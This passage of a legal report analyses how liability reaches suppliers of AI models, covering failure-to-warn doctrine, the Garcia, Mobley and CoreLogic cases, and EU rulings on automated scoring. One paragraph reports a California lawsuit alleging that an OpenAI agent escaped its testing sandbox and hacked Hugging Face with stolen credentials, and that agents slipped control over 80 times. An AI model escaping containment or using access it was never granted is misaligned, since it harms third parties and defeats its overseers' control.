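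Under the court's test, a supplier can meet its duty to warn the eventual users by either adequately warning its immediate buyer or selling to a buyer that it knows is aware, or should be aware, of the specific danger. In either case, the supplier must also actually and reasonably rely on that buyer to warn the people further down the chain. The supplier has to prove that it met both requirements, and the jury usually decides whether its reliance was reasonable.

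Special Electric had trouble with each step. Witnesses disagreed about whether its bags had carried warnings, and a plant supervisor recalled none on the crocidolite until the early 1980s. Johns-Manville had known about the hazards of asbestos since the 1930s, but nobody proved that it knew how much more dangerous crocidolite was than other kinds. At least one Special Electric salesman had told customers that crocidolite was safer. The company also never tried to show the jury that it was relying on Johns-Manville to warn anyone. Such reliance would have been hard to justify, since a former employee testified that Johns-Manville had failed to warn its own workers before the mid-1970s.

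Two justices agreed with the result but thought the test too lenient. Chief Justice Tani Cantil-Sakauye objected to excusing a supplier because its buyer "should be" aware of a danger, when putting a warning in the sales contract or on the packaging costs almost nothing. She argued that if each company may assume the next one knows, a product can pass down the chain without anyone giving a warning. The majority answered that a buyer's expertise replaces an actual warning only in narrow circumstances, and that the supplier must still have had good reason to expect the buyer to warn others.

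Two related rules have similar names. The sophisticated user rule removes the duty to warn people who already know of a danger, or should know of it from their training, such as certified technicians who work with a common refrigerant. The learned intermediary rule lets makers of prescription drugs and medical devices warn the doctor instead of the patient.

### When the buyer knows and its workers do not

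The defence succeeded in *Persons v. Salomon North America* (1990), where a California appeal court ruled for a manufacturer of ski bindings. The manufacturer had told a rental shop which boots were incompatible with its bindings and how to treat those boots. It had no effective way to reach individual skiers, and the shop had its own legal duty to them.

A business customer's own legal duty to warn people does not always settle whether its supplier must warn them too. In *Humble Sand & Gravel, Inc. v. Gomez* (2004), Raymond Gomez had contracted silicosis, an incurable lung disease, from blasting steel tubing with flint. The Texas Supreme Court held that flint suppliers did not have to warn employers in the trade, who had long known that the dust could kill and that workers needed hoods with their own air supply. But most workers did not know this. Humble, the supplier, argued that it could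 leave warning them to employers, because the law already required employers to protect and inform their staff. The court did not accept this as a complete answer, since the evidence showed that employers often ignored the rules and regulators seldom enforced them.

Gomez did not win outright either. The court ordered a new trial because nobody had shown that warnings from flint suppliers could generally reach the workers. It also held that the duty had to be the same for every flint supplier, since none could reasonably investigate how careful each customer was. In *Webb*, by contrast, the court considered what one supplier knew about one buyer. A model developer could fare differently under these two approaches, because a company that runs its model on its own computers can check on customers at much lower cost than Humble, a family firm with eight employees, could have.

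### Have courts applied the doctrine to AI?

No court appears to have applied the sophisticated intermediary doctrine to the supplier of an AI model. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, a law firm's overview, notes that there is little case law on patients' claims over AI tools. The closest decision it describes is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, which concerned software for preventing cardiovascular disease. The licence gave the clinic final responsibility for interpreting scans and making diagnoses, and the court held that the developer owed no duty of care on those matters. That reasoning helps developers, but it depended on which company was responsible for diagnosis, not on whether a warning was likely to reach anyone.

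McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*, report that a failure-to-warn claim against a chatbot company survived a motion to dismiss in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. But the plaintiff sued over an app that the public used directly, so the decision offers little guidance on warnings sent through a business customer.

### Which documents could count as a warning?

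Model developers already publish documents that might serve as warnings to their customers. A system card describes how the developer tested a model and what weaknesses it found. Usage policies set out what customers may not do with the model, and release notes announce changes. The EU's AI Act now requires developers to prepare some documentation for their customers, but an American court would consider whether the documents adequately described the particular danger.

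In the flint case, Humble's first label warned only that the product might harm workers' health if they did not use proper protective equipment. Gomez's experts criticised it for not mentioning death or specifying an air-fed hood, so a worker might have thought a paper mask was enough. A notice that a model "may make mistakes" and that users should check its answers has much the same faults, because a triage nurse can't tell from it which answers to distrust or how badly wrong they may be.

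Researchers can be far more specific. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that ChatGPT Health correctly handled classic emergencies such as stroke, but told patients with impending respiratory failure or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to seek evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. When family or friends played down the symptoms in borderline cases, its advice shifted, mostly towards less urgent care. A software firm given this information about a model could write a rule to catch the cases the model tends to miss.

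A developer that publishes only an overall error rate can also understate the danger to the patients most likely to die from a mistake. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that Grok 4.1 underrated the urgency in 13.3% of all its responses to respiratory questions, but in 22% of those to high-risk cases. However, a customer who receives too many caveats may read none of them, and Hogan Lovells points out that developers must disclose uncertainty without exaggerating it or making the tool useless.

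A usage policy is weaker evidence of a warning than a system card. A ban on medical use does not describe what the model gets wrong, and a developer that knowingly sells to a medical software firm can hardly cite the ban as its reason for expecting the firm to warn hospitals. The way the developer delivers the information also matters. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, disputes over chatbot warnings often depend on how visible, timely and frequent the warnings were, rather than on whether the terms of service contained them. By the same logic, a direct message to the engineers building a triage tool should count for more than a paragraph deep in a document on the developer's website.

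Publishing a weakness can also hurt the developer in court. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, the complaint in *Winters v. OpenAI* uses the company's system card, which acknowledged unresolved risks of emotional over-reliance, to argue that OpenAI knew of the danger. But in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the company cited its published safety scorecard in its defence, as evidence of thorough testing. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* predicts that OpenAI's lawyers will use a system card in a similar defence in another case, and that the other side will reply that disclosure is irrelevant.

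Ramakrishnan worries that the prospect of being sued discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. The intermediary doctrine partly offsets this, because a developer that has told its customers nothing about a risk can use the defence only by proving that they already knew of it or should have known. The doctrine would work better if courts treated a candid system card as a warning as readily as they treat it as proof that the developer knew of the risk, at least where the developer made sure that its customers received the card.

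### Which customers already know the danger?

After *Webb*, a customer's general expertise is not enough to let a supplier rely on it to warn the public. Johns-Manville probably knew more about asbestos than any other company in America, yet that did not establish that it knew the particular dangers of crocidolite. A hospital knows that a swollen calf and breathlessness can mean a clot in the lungs, but it may not know that a particular model misses the connection. The software firm's engineers know that language models make mistakes, but they may not know about this one either.

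*Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a paper from the software trade group BSA, uses such gaps in knowledge to argue that each company should answer only for what it can see. But in a failure-to-warn case, the same gaps make it harder for a developer to argue that its customers did not need a warning.

*From "assistant" to "autonomous"* argues that the learned intermediary rule rests partly on the doctor's ability to judge a product's risks. It argues that this assumption fails when a model produces fluent but invented evidence, because the developer is then better placed than the clinician to spot the failure. More moderately, *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* suggests that the rule may still protect the developer from failure-to-warn claims if a clinician exercises independent judgment over the AI's output. However, scholars have questioned how much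 a doctor can contribute when the system's reasoning is hidden.

The objection is strongest for defects that show up only across thousands of cases. A nurse can notice that one score looks wrong, but not that the model underrates one kind of patient 20% of the time. A customer can still become sophisticated in the sense that matters in *Webb*. If the software firm ran its own tests on chest complaints, saw the model fail and sold the assistant anyway, the developer could argue that a warning would have added nothing. The developer would have to show that, when it sold access, it knew that the firm knew or should have known of the failure.

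### Relying on a customer the developer can watch

The *Webb* court thought direct warnings were often impractical for bulk suppliers, who deliver material in tank trucks and cannot identify the final users. Cantil-Sakauye doubted this even for asbestos. She suggested that information technology might now allow suppliers to find and contact the people who use their materials.

A developer that hosts its model and logs its customers' requests is much better placed to warn the public than the seller of a truckload of chemicals. It could attach a caution to every answer about chest symptoms, although the software firm would decide whether the nurse's screen displayed it. The developer might learn from its logs that a customer is sorting emergency patients, but not whether the hospital had trained its nurses.

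These facts affect two parts of the test, the first of which is the customer's reliability. The California court held that a supplier cannot reasonably ignore known facts that point to a substantial risk that the buyer will fail to warn. A developer that had seen the software firm delete its cautions from the assistant's answers could no longer claim to rely on the firm. If the developer had never looked, a jury would have to decide what a reasonable developer would have known. That should depend on the danger involved, since the court also suggested that a supplier of something extremely dangerous may need to ask about its buyer's warning practices. A contract requiring the firm to pass on warnings would help the developer only until the developer learned that the firm was breaking it.

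The other is what the developer can do once it has doubts. Under comment n, telling an unreliable buyer about a danger may not be enough. A developer that hosts the model can do more than a supplier whose goods have already shipped, because it can suspend access. A lawsuit reported by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, suggests how a claimant might base an argument on that power. The plaintiff, who says a ChatGPT user had targeted her, alleges that OpenAI's safety systems deactivated his account, that employees restored it, and that the company did nothing after she warned it about him. The case concerns a consumer account, and the allegations are unproven.

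The power to suspend access does not by itself create a duty to use it. Shutting off a triage assistant during a busy night could endanger patients too. A reasonable developer might first contact the software firm, then the hospital if it can identify it, and set a deadline for a correction before cutting off the service.

### Where warnings stop working

Sometimes neither the developer nor the customer knows of a danger when the model is sold. In California, as in most states, a supplier must warn only of risks that it knew of or could have known from the available science. A developer would therefore be liable for failing to disclose an error that routine testing would have revealed, but not one that nobody could have discovered. What counts as routine testing for a general-purpose model is unsettled, but a developer that knows many of its customers work in medicine will find it harder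 to justify having run no medical tests.

Warnings traditionally accompany a product that stays the same after the sale, but a developer can change a hosted model overnight. A hospital may have learned to double-check one kind of case, only for the next version to fail on another. After an update, the developer therefore can't reasonably rely on a warning it gave about the old version. It decides when to make the change and has a list of the customers affected, so it can easily notify them. Release notes could meet the duty if they described the change in behaviour, but the software firm couldn't learn from "improved reasoning" how the model's handling of chest pain had changed.

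Self-service accounts fit the doctrine badly, because anyone with a payment card may be able to build a medical tool on a model without speaking to the developer. Comment n suggests that it may be improper for a supplier to entrust a warning about a highly dangerous article to a buyer "of whose character he knows nothing". A developer could still sensibly let small or low-risk customers sign up freely, while requiring those doing medical work to identify themselves, describe the product and confirm that they had read the relevant warnings. The developer would then have some evidence that it had actually relied on the customer to warn users, which Special Electric lacked.

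*Operational Agency* (2026) cites the rule in the *Restatement (Third)* that a warning does not replace reasonably safe design where the supplier can reasonably remove the risk. If a modest amount of further training would teach the model to recognise a clot, the developer cannot just tell its customers that the model misses clots and keep selling it. The sophisticated intermediary doctrine is a defence only to failure-to-warn claims, so a design claim can still proceed.

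### The doctrine applied to variants A and C

Suppose the developer in Variant A had found in testing that its model misses this sign of a clot. If it told the software firm which cases the model underrated, and had no reason to think the firm would keep this from hospitals, it would be in a similar position to the ski-binding manufacturer. If it said only that outputs may be inaccurate, it would be closer to Special Electric, whose buyer knew about asbestos but not necessarily about the most dangerous kind.

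The patient would also have to show that a proper warning would have made a difference. The warning would have to reach the nurse, since a man struggling to breathe in an emergency department can't evaluate software. The patient has a fairly good argument here, because if the software firm had known, it could have added a simple rule that gives any breathless patient with a swollen calf a high score, whatever the model's answer. Gomez had a similar advantage, because he testified that he would have given up blasting if a label had mentioned death.

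If nobody knew about the error, the developer could defeat the warning claim by proving that reasonable testing would not have found it. The patient could still argue that the model's design was defective.

In Variant C, hurried nurses follow the score even though the software firm has told the hospital that the score is only an aid to judgment. Hogan Lovells advises companies to say this in their marketing and training materials, and the *Sampson* decision suggests that a clear division of responsibility can protect a supplier. The hospital also knows its own staffing levels better than anyone upstream. Like the blasting companies in the flint case, the hospital had the information it needed and failed to act on it.

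That does not entirely protect the software firm. The Texas court did not let suppliers assume that employers would look after their workers when the evidence showed that they often didn't. If the firm's own records show that nurses accept 99% of scores, including some that are plainly wrong, repeating that the score is "only an aid" is no longer a reasonable way to protect patients. Another warning might achieve little, because the nurses lack time rather than information. Even very experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment. Changing the product, for example by asking the nurse to enter an urgency level before the score appears, would probably do more, so this is mainly a question of design.

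The model developer is one step further from the nurses. It did not design their screen, and it could not learn from a log of requests and answers whether anyone had overruled a score. Unless the software firm or a hospital had reported the problem, the developer could reasonably leave the warning about over-reliance to the companies that dealt with the nurses.

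## How have American courts treated AI suppliers one step removed from the harm?

Three American lawsuits concern whether a company should answer for harm that reached someone through another business. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued Google over a start-up's chatbot app. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants are suing the maker of software that employers use to screen them. In the CoreLogic litigation, a tenant sued the company whose service had searched her son's criminal record for a landlord. Only the CoreLogic case has gone to trial, and CoreLogic won.

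### Google and the Character.AI app

Sewell Setzer began using Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI-generated characters, in April 2023, shortly after he turned 14. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he had become addicted to the app and fallen in love with a chatbot version of Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. She sued Character Technologies, which ran the app; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google.

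Google did not run the app, but Shazeer and De Freitas had worked there as engineers on large language models before they started the company. The law professor Eric Goldman recounts in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Google later licensed the start-up's technology, hired key engineers and provided cloud computing. Garcia also alleged that Google had decided in 2021 not to release the chatbot after employees warned that people might read too much meaning into a language model's words.

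Google asked the court to dismiss the claim that it had supplied a component of the app. It argued that Garcia had not alleged either that any proprietary Google part had gone into the app or that Google had substantially participated in an integration (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?*, 2025). These arguments correspond to the two routes to liability under the component parts rule. Judge Anne Conway rejected them on 21 May 2025, pointing to allegations that engineers had invented and first built the underlying model at Google, that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that its cloud infrastructure was essential to developing and operating the app. If true, these facts could amount to substantial participation.

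The judge also let Garcia argue that Google aided and abetted the start-up's wrongdoing. She thought a jury could infer from the 2021 warnings that Google knew the product was defective. She distinguished *Twitter v. Taamneh*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court refused to hold Twitter liable for terrorists' use of its platform, because Twitter offered the same service to everyone, whereas Google had allegedly tailored its cloud services to Character Technologies' needs.

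Google told Law360 that it and Character.AI were entirely separate companies and that it had not created, designed or managed Character.AI's app "or any component part of it" (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, 2025).

### What the Google ruling settled

Conway did not decide whether Google's denial was true, and Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, told Law360 that the court "did not pick winners or losers". Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* explains that a defendant who moves to dismiss argues that the plaintiff would have no claim even if every allegation were correct. If the judge denies the motion, the case continues to the exchange of evidence, and the defendant can still win before or at trial.

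Goldman points out that the judge could not consider, for instance, what Google or the start-up had done to address the employees' concerns after 2021. Such evidence might have defeated the claim that Google knew of a defect. No jury heard it, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so Google's participation in the app remains an allegation. The ruling does not bind other judges, although lawyers can cite it for its reasoning.

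Goldman feared that, under the ruling, any company that offers a model for use in other firms' products might face strict liability. He predicted that developers would respond by selling only their own finished products. But the allegations against Google went well beyond offering a model. Few developers have previously employed a customer's founders, licensed the customer's technology and built the first version of its model. A developer that sells a hospital software firm the same access as everyone else could fairly argue that its case differs from *Garcia*.

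His worry is more justified about cloud computing, because every developer that hosts its model gives customers access to infrastructure they cannot do without. If that counted as participation, the exception would leave little of the component parts rule. Conway relied on the allegations together and did not need to say which were essential, and the settlement left that question open.

The ruling also drew a distinction that could matter to companies selling models that mostly produce text. Conway treated the app as a product only where Garcia's claims concerned defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks or of a way to report problems, and not where they concerned its ideas or expressions. Goldman considers the distinction illusory because nobody can discuss what is wrong with such an app without discussing what it does. A triage score would test the distinction differently, because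 the score is the model's output but a patient would be complaining that it was inaccurate, as they might about a faulty thermometer.

### Workday and the job applicants

Derek Mobley applied for at least 80 to 100 jobs with employers that he believed used Workday's software, and he says they all rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, under federal laws against discrimination by race, age and disability. Those laws bind employers, but Workday was not the prospective employer for any of these jobs.

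Mobley answered that the laws define an employer to include the employer's agents. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, he alleged in his amended complaint that employers had delegated parts of their selection decisions to Workday. People usually invoke agency to hold a principal, such as an employer, liable for what its agent did, but Mobley used it to argue that a statute aimed at the principal also covered the agent.

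On 12 July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the lawsuit to proceed on that theory. Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a summary by another law firm, notes that she rejected the separate argument that Workday was an "employment agency". She contrasted Workday with the supplier of a spreadsheet or an email program. An employer can use either to sort or reject applicants, but the supplier does none of the hiring. Mobley alleged that Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others, and did more than mechanically apply employers' criteria.

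Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) attributes the decision partly to the judge's desire to avoid a loophole that would let employers hand their screening to outside firms that the discrimination laws did not reach. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces those laws, supported Mobley's agency theory in a brief.

### Where *Mobley* stood in late 2026

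The case has grown but is not much closer to an answer. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective action on the age claim, which allowed other older applicants to receive notice of the lawsuit and join it. More than 15,000 joined. To get preliminary approval, Mobley only had to substantially allege that the applicants' situations were similar, and Workday could ask the judge to reconsider after the parties exchanged more evidence.

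Workday meanwhile argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination statute does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, according to the trade publication HR Dive. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice falls more heavily on a protected group without adequate justification. Two federal appeals courts had agreed with Workday's reading, but the age claim was still in the case in November. In June 2026 Lin also let claims under California's employment law continue. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, she found a sufficient connection with the state because Workday allegedly designs, develops and operates its screening tools there.

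The plaintiffs now want Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed this and asked her to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, each customer turns on and configures the disputed features, and each employer's recruiters decide whom to reject. It also argues there is no evidence that its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the age claim. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

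Workday's strongest argument is that employers configure its software differently. If one employer lets the software reject people automatically and another ignores its rankings, Workday might be an agent of only the first. The judge might then have to examine the facts employer by employer, which would make a nationwide class hard to sustain but would not disprove the agency theory.

Workday also compares the 112 employers in the plaintiffs' declarations that had enabled a disputed feature with nearly 500 that had not. Applicants to both groups reported the same outcomes, rejection or no response. This is fairly weak evidence, because most applicants for most jobs get one or the other. A useful comparison would show whether older applicants did worse where the features were on, but Workday says the lawsuit data contain no ages.

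Even if Mobley won completely, a foundation model developer would not necessarily be liable. Workday sells finished hiring software directly to employers, so its position resembles that of the software firm in the triage example. If such a vendor built its tool on another company's model, employers would have delegated their screening to the vendor and might not know the developer's name. The developer could then argue that it was like the supplier of a spreadsheet. The comparison is imperfect because a spreadsheet applies the formula its user enters, while a model that ranks applicants also draws on what it learned in training.

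### CoreLogic and the landlord's decision

In April 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked to move from her rented apartment in Windham, Connecticut, to a larger one with her son Mikhail, who had suffered a brain injury in an accident the year before. WinnResidential, which managed the building, checked him with CrimSAFE, a CoreLogic service that searches criminal records. CrimSAFE returned "Record(s) Found", and WinnResidential turned him down. Arroyo did not find out until December that the record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, which was later withdrawn. WinnResidential let Mikhail move in more than a year after rejecting him.

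Arroyo sued CoreLogic under the Fair Housing Act, arguing that refusing tenants because of their criminal records has a disparate impact on Hispanic applicants. After a ten-day trial, a federal judge in Connecticut concluded in 2023 that the Act did not apply to CoreLogic because the landlord made the decisions. The Second Circuit upheld the result for a different reason in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* on 20 February 2026. It held that the Act excludes no class of defendants. Banks, local governments and estate agents can all violate it without owning the housing. But a plaintiff must prove that the defendant's own conduct proximately caused the refusal, and Arroyo had not.

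The Supreme Court has interpreted proximate cause under the Fair Housing Act to require a direct relation between the conduct and the injury. Foreseeability isn't enough, and liability generally goes no further than the first step in the chain of events. WinnResidential made several decisions between CoreLogic's supply of the service and the refusal of the apartment. It chose which offences counted and how far back to search, up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges. It controlled which employees saw the full record and what message accompanied the result, and it decided whether to investigate further and whether to accept the tenant. In its default message, CoreLogic told WinnResidential to check whether the records applied to the applicant and then follow its own policies.

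Arroyo argued that CoreLogic could have prevented the harm by leaving out charges that had not led to a conviction. The court replied that federal law allows companies to report such charges for up to seven years. Making CoreLogic liable for reporting lawful information that a landlord might misuse would extend liability well past the first step in the causal chain.

She also relied on the "cat's paw" theory from employment law, under which a company can be liable when an unprejudiced manager dismisses someone because of a biased supervisor's report. The Second Circuit said the theory covers decision-makers who act as a conduit for someone else's bias. WinnResidential had applied its own policies, so it was not passing on any bias from CoreLogic.

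The opinion is weakest on how much judgment anyone at WinnResidential actually exercised. The on-site manager saw only that the search had found something, did not verify it as the message instructed, and told Arroyo that Mikhail could not have the apartment. In an earlier proceeding, WinnResidential had said that it did not know the facts behind applicants' records and trusted CoreLogic's reports. The court nevertheless treated this as WinnResidential's doing. CrimSAFE gave every user the full record by default, and WinnResidential had changed the setting because it feared that leasing commissions might influence on-site staff.

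*CoreLogic* has more authority than the *Garcia* and *Mobley* rulings because an appeal court decided it on a full trial record, but it has limits as a precedent for AI. Appeal judges overturn a trial judge's finding on proximate cause only for clear error, so a different record could lead to a different result. The direct-relation test also applies only under particular federal statutes. An injured patient suing in negligence would face a foreseeability test, which is usually easier to satisfy.

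CrimSAFE also had little in common with a language model. It looked for records that matched the landlord's settings. If it had instead predicted from thousands of past tenancies who would make a bad tenant, the landlord could not have chosen the criteria in the same sense, and the court could not so easily have attributed the policies to the landlord.

### Suits over products that the developer runs itself

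Most of the prominent lawsuits against model developers do not raise these problems. In June 2026 Michael Lines sued OpenAI in San Francisco for defective design, failure to warn and negligence. The same month Florida filed what its attorney general called the first state-led lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman. Fortune (2026) reported that the state accused the company of aggressively marketing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks. Every defendant in the *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is either an OpenAI company or Altman.

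*People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed on 16 November 2026, is even further from the usual supply chain. In July an OpenAI agent had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI said the agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). California alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. The state also claims that OpenAI officials told investigators the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

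The state is suing under its unfair competition law and for public nuisance, a wrong that endangers or interferes with the public. It wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, restore money that people and organisations lost, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. Boone also reports that the state wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident. No court has ruled on the allegations.

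In all of these suits, as in the Winters case over ChatGPT's health advice, OpenAI both trained the model and ran the product or the test, so a judge does not need to decide whether the fault lay in the model or in something another firm added to it. Hugging Face had no part in the test, but OpenAI was still the only company between it and the agent.

These suits could still change the law for upstream developers. Judges may decide when a chatbot is a product, what a plaintiff must prove about the effect of its answers, and how much a developer has to know before it must act. But a verdict that ChatGPT was defective might not help a later plaintiff who sues over a triage assistant that uses the same model, because the defect might lie in instructions that OpenAI wrote for ChatGPT and that the assistant does not contain.

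### The facts that mattered to the judges

*Garcia* rested on state tort law, *Mobley* rests on employment discrimination law and *CoreLogic* on housing law. Nobody has tested the allegations against Google or Workday at trial. None of the three suppliers was a developer whose only tie to its customer was selling it access to a general-purpose model. With so few rulings, the judges' reasons are a better guide than who won.

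Control over the criteria mattered most in the two discrimination cases. CoreLogic's customer, the landlord, had chosen which records would count against a tenant, while Workday's software allegedly went beyond the employers' criteria. In Variant B of the triage example, the software firm, not the hospital, wrote the instruction to keep referrals down. The firm therefore could not use CoreLogic's defence that the customer set the policy, but the model developer could. In Variant A the developer would lose this defence too, because the model's tendency to miss a clot came from the developer's training and no customer chose it.

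Conway also considered what Google had done for this customer in particular. The two companies had shared engineers, and Google had tailored services to the start-up's needs, which made Google look like a participant in the app. A developer that offers identical access to thousands of firms has a much better claim to be a mere supplier.

The supplier's knowledge counted in *Garcia*, but Arroyo's arguments about foreseeable harm failed under the Fair Housing Act. The man sent home from the emergency department would be suing under tort law, so his case is closer to *Garcia*. But the 2021 warnings supported Garcia's claim only alongside allegations that Google had helped build the app. Neither ruling supports making a developer liable simply because it knew that hospitals used its model.

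Clear statements about who decides can help a supplier. CoreLogic's default message helped it, and in the earlier *Sampson* case over heart software, the supplier was helped by a licence that left diagnosis to the clinic. These statements are more convincing when the product works as they describe. If the triage assistant's screen called the score an aid to judgment but the software automatically moved low-scoring patients to the back of the queue, the software firm would look more like Workday as Mobley describes it than like CoreLogic.

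The harder case is a customer that could make its own decision but simply follows the supplier's output. The Second Circuit asked what WinnResidential had the power to do, and gave little weight to the fact that its on-site manager had simply acted on the report. The EU's Court of Justice, by contrast, asked in *SCHUFA* how heavily lenders relied on an outside company's credit score. In Variant C, the nurses can overrule the score but almost never do, so the choice between these approaches could determine whether the software firm can say that the hospital made the decision.

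## When does a supplier's output count as the decision itself?

In *SCHUFA*, decided in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that a credit agency can itself make an automated decision about a borrower, even though a bank sends the refusal. The court was interpreting a data protection law in a case about a company that sells credit scores. Applying the ruling to the developer of a general-purpose model takes several further steps, some of them doubtful.

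### What Article 22 forbids

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations in the EU handle information about people. Most of its duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A "processor" handles data for a controller and must follow the controller's instructions. A hospital is normally the controller of its patients' records, and a company that stores them for the hospital is a processor.

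Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Although the article is worded as a right, the CJEU treats it as a general prohibition, which applies whether or not anyone objects.

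The prohibition does not apply if a contract with the person makes the decision necessary, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A controller that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Only explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest can justify basing an automated decision on health records or other sensitive data. The controller must also give people "meaningful information about the logic involved".

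A company that only produced scores had an obvious way to stay outside these rules, which was to say that it decided nothing.

### The refused loan

SCHUFA, a private German company, tells lenders and other businesses how likely consumers are to pay. It calculates a score by placing each person in a group with similar characteristics and assuming that the person will behave as the group has. A lender turned down a woman, named only as OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it merely supplied information and that its customers made the decisions, much as Workday and CoreLogic have argued in America.

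OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in 2020, and OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The judges doubted SCHUFA's account because in practice the score normally settled whether and how a lender would deal with an applicant. They asked the CJEU whether creating a score automatically is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to start, carry out or end a contract.

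### How the Court reached its answer

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR does not define "decision". In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call *SCHUFA*, the CJEU read the word broadly, relying on a line in the preamble under which a decision "may include a measure". It concluded that a decision could cover the calculation of a person's creditworthiness.

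The automation requirement was easily met because the Court looked at SCHUFA's calculation rather than the bank's handling of the application, and nobody disputed that the scoring was automated. A bank employee might read the file afterwards, but the relevant decision had already been made.

To assess the effect on OQ, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases". A score that plays "a determining role in the granting of credit" therefore affects the person significantly, and producing it counts as a decision in itself.

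Commentators often render that phrase as "decisive role", while the formal ruling at the end of the judgment returns to "draws strongly". The two expressions differ slightly in meaning, because a bank could draw strongly on a score while giving equal weight to the applicant's income, and then the score alone would not determine the outcome. German was the language of the case, and the German ruling uses *maßgeblich*, which can mean either "decisive" or merely "significant". The Court set no percentage, and it did not need to because the facts were so close to the extreme. Colorado's legislature has adopted another phrase, "materially influence", for a similar problem.

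The Court's main reason was that any other reading would leave a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA, even though its score had largely determined the refusal. OQ could not then demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which would not have made an automated decision. The bank might owe her an explanation, but it generally would not have the information to give one.

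Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless an exception applies. The only possible exception in Germany was a provision of the federal data protection act, and the Wiesbaden judges had serious doubts about it, partly because it regulates the use of scores and not their creation. The CJEU left them to decide whether it qualified.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, observed that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks used it. This is awkward because the legal character of a supplier's act then depends on what its customer does next. The same score could be a decision at a bank that rejects every low scorer but only information at a bank whose staff study payslips. This was only a slight problem for SCHUFA, which sold scores for use in lending decisions and can hardly have been surprised by how banks used them.

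### What the scorer then has to explain

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) shows that a supplier in SCHUFA's position can be ordered to explain its assessment. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet, not the phone company, to explain the logic of the assessment. The firm pleaded trade secrecy and lost in 2019.

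The firm had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. The Vienna authorities responsible for enforcing the 2019 judgment nevertheless thought the firm had done enough, so CK went to court again. A court-appointed expert said she needed her own data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert added that the firm should give her a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answers.

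In February 2025 the CJEU held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, however complex the calculation. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step does not satisfy this right, because an ordinary person could not follow it. It may be enough to tell someone how much different data would have changed the result.

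The Court also held that a company that believes an explanation would expose trade secrets must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally put business secrets ahead of access to such information.

The ruling adds little to the meaning of "determining role", because the Vienna judges had asked only about the explanation and the CJEU did not examine how heavily the phone company had relied on the score. The ruling matters to suppliers in practice because once their output counts as a decision, they need a true and intelligible account of how it came about.

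### National courts and the proposed amendment

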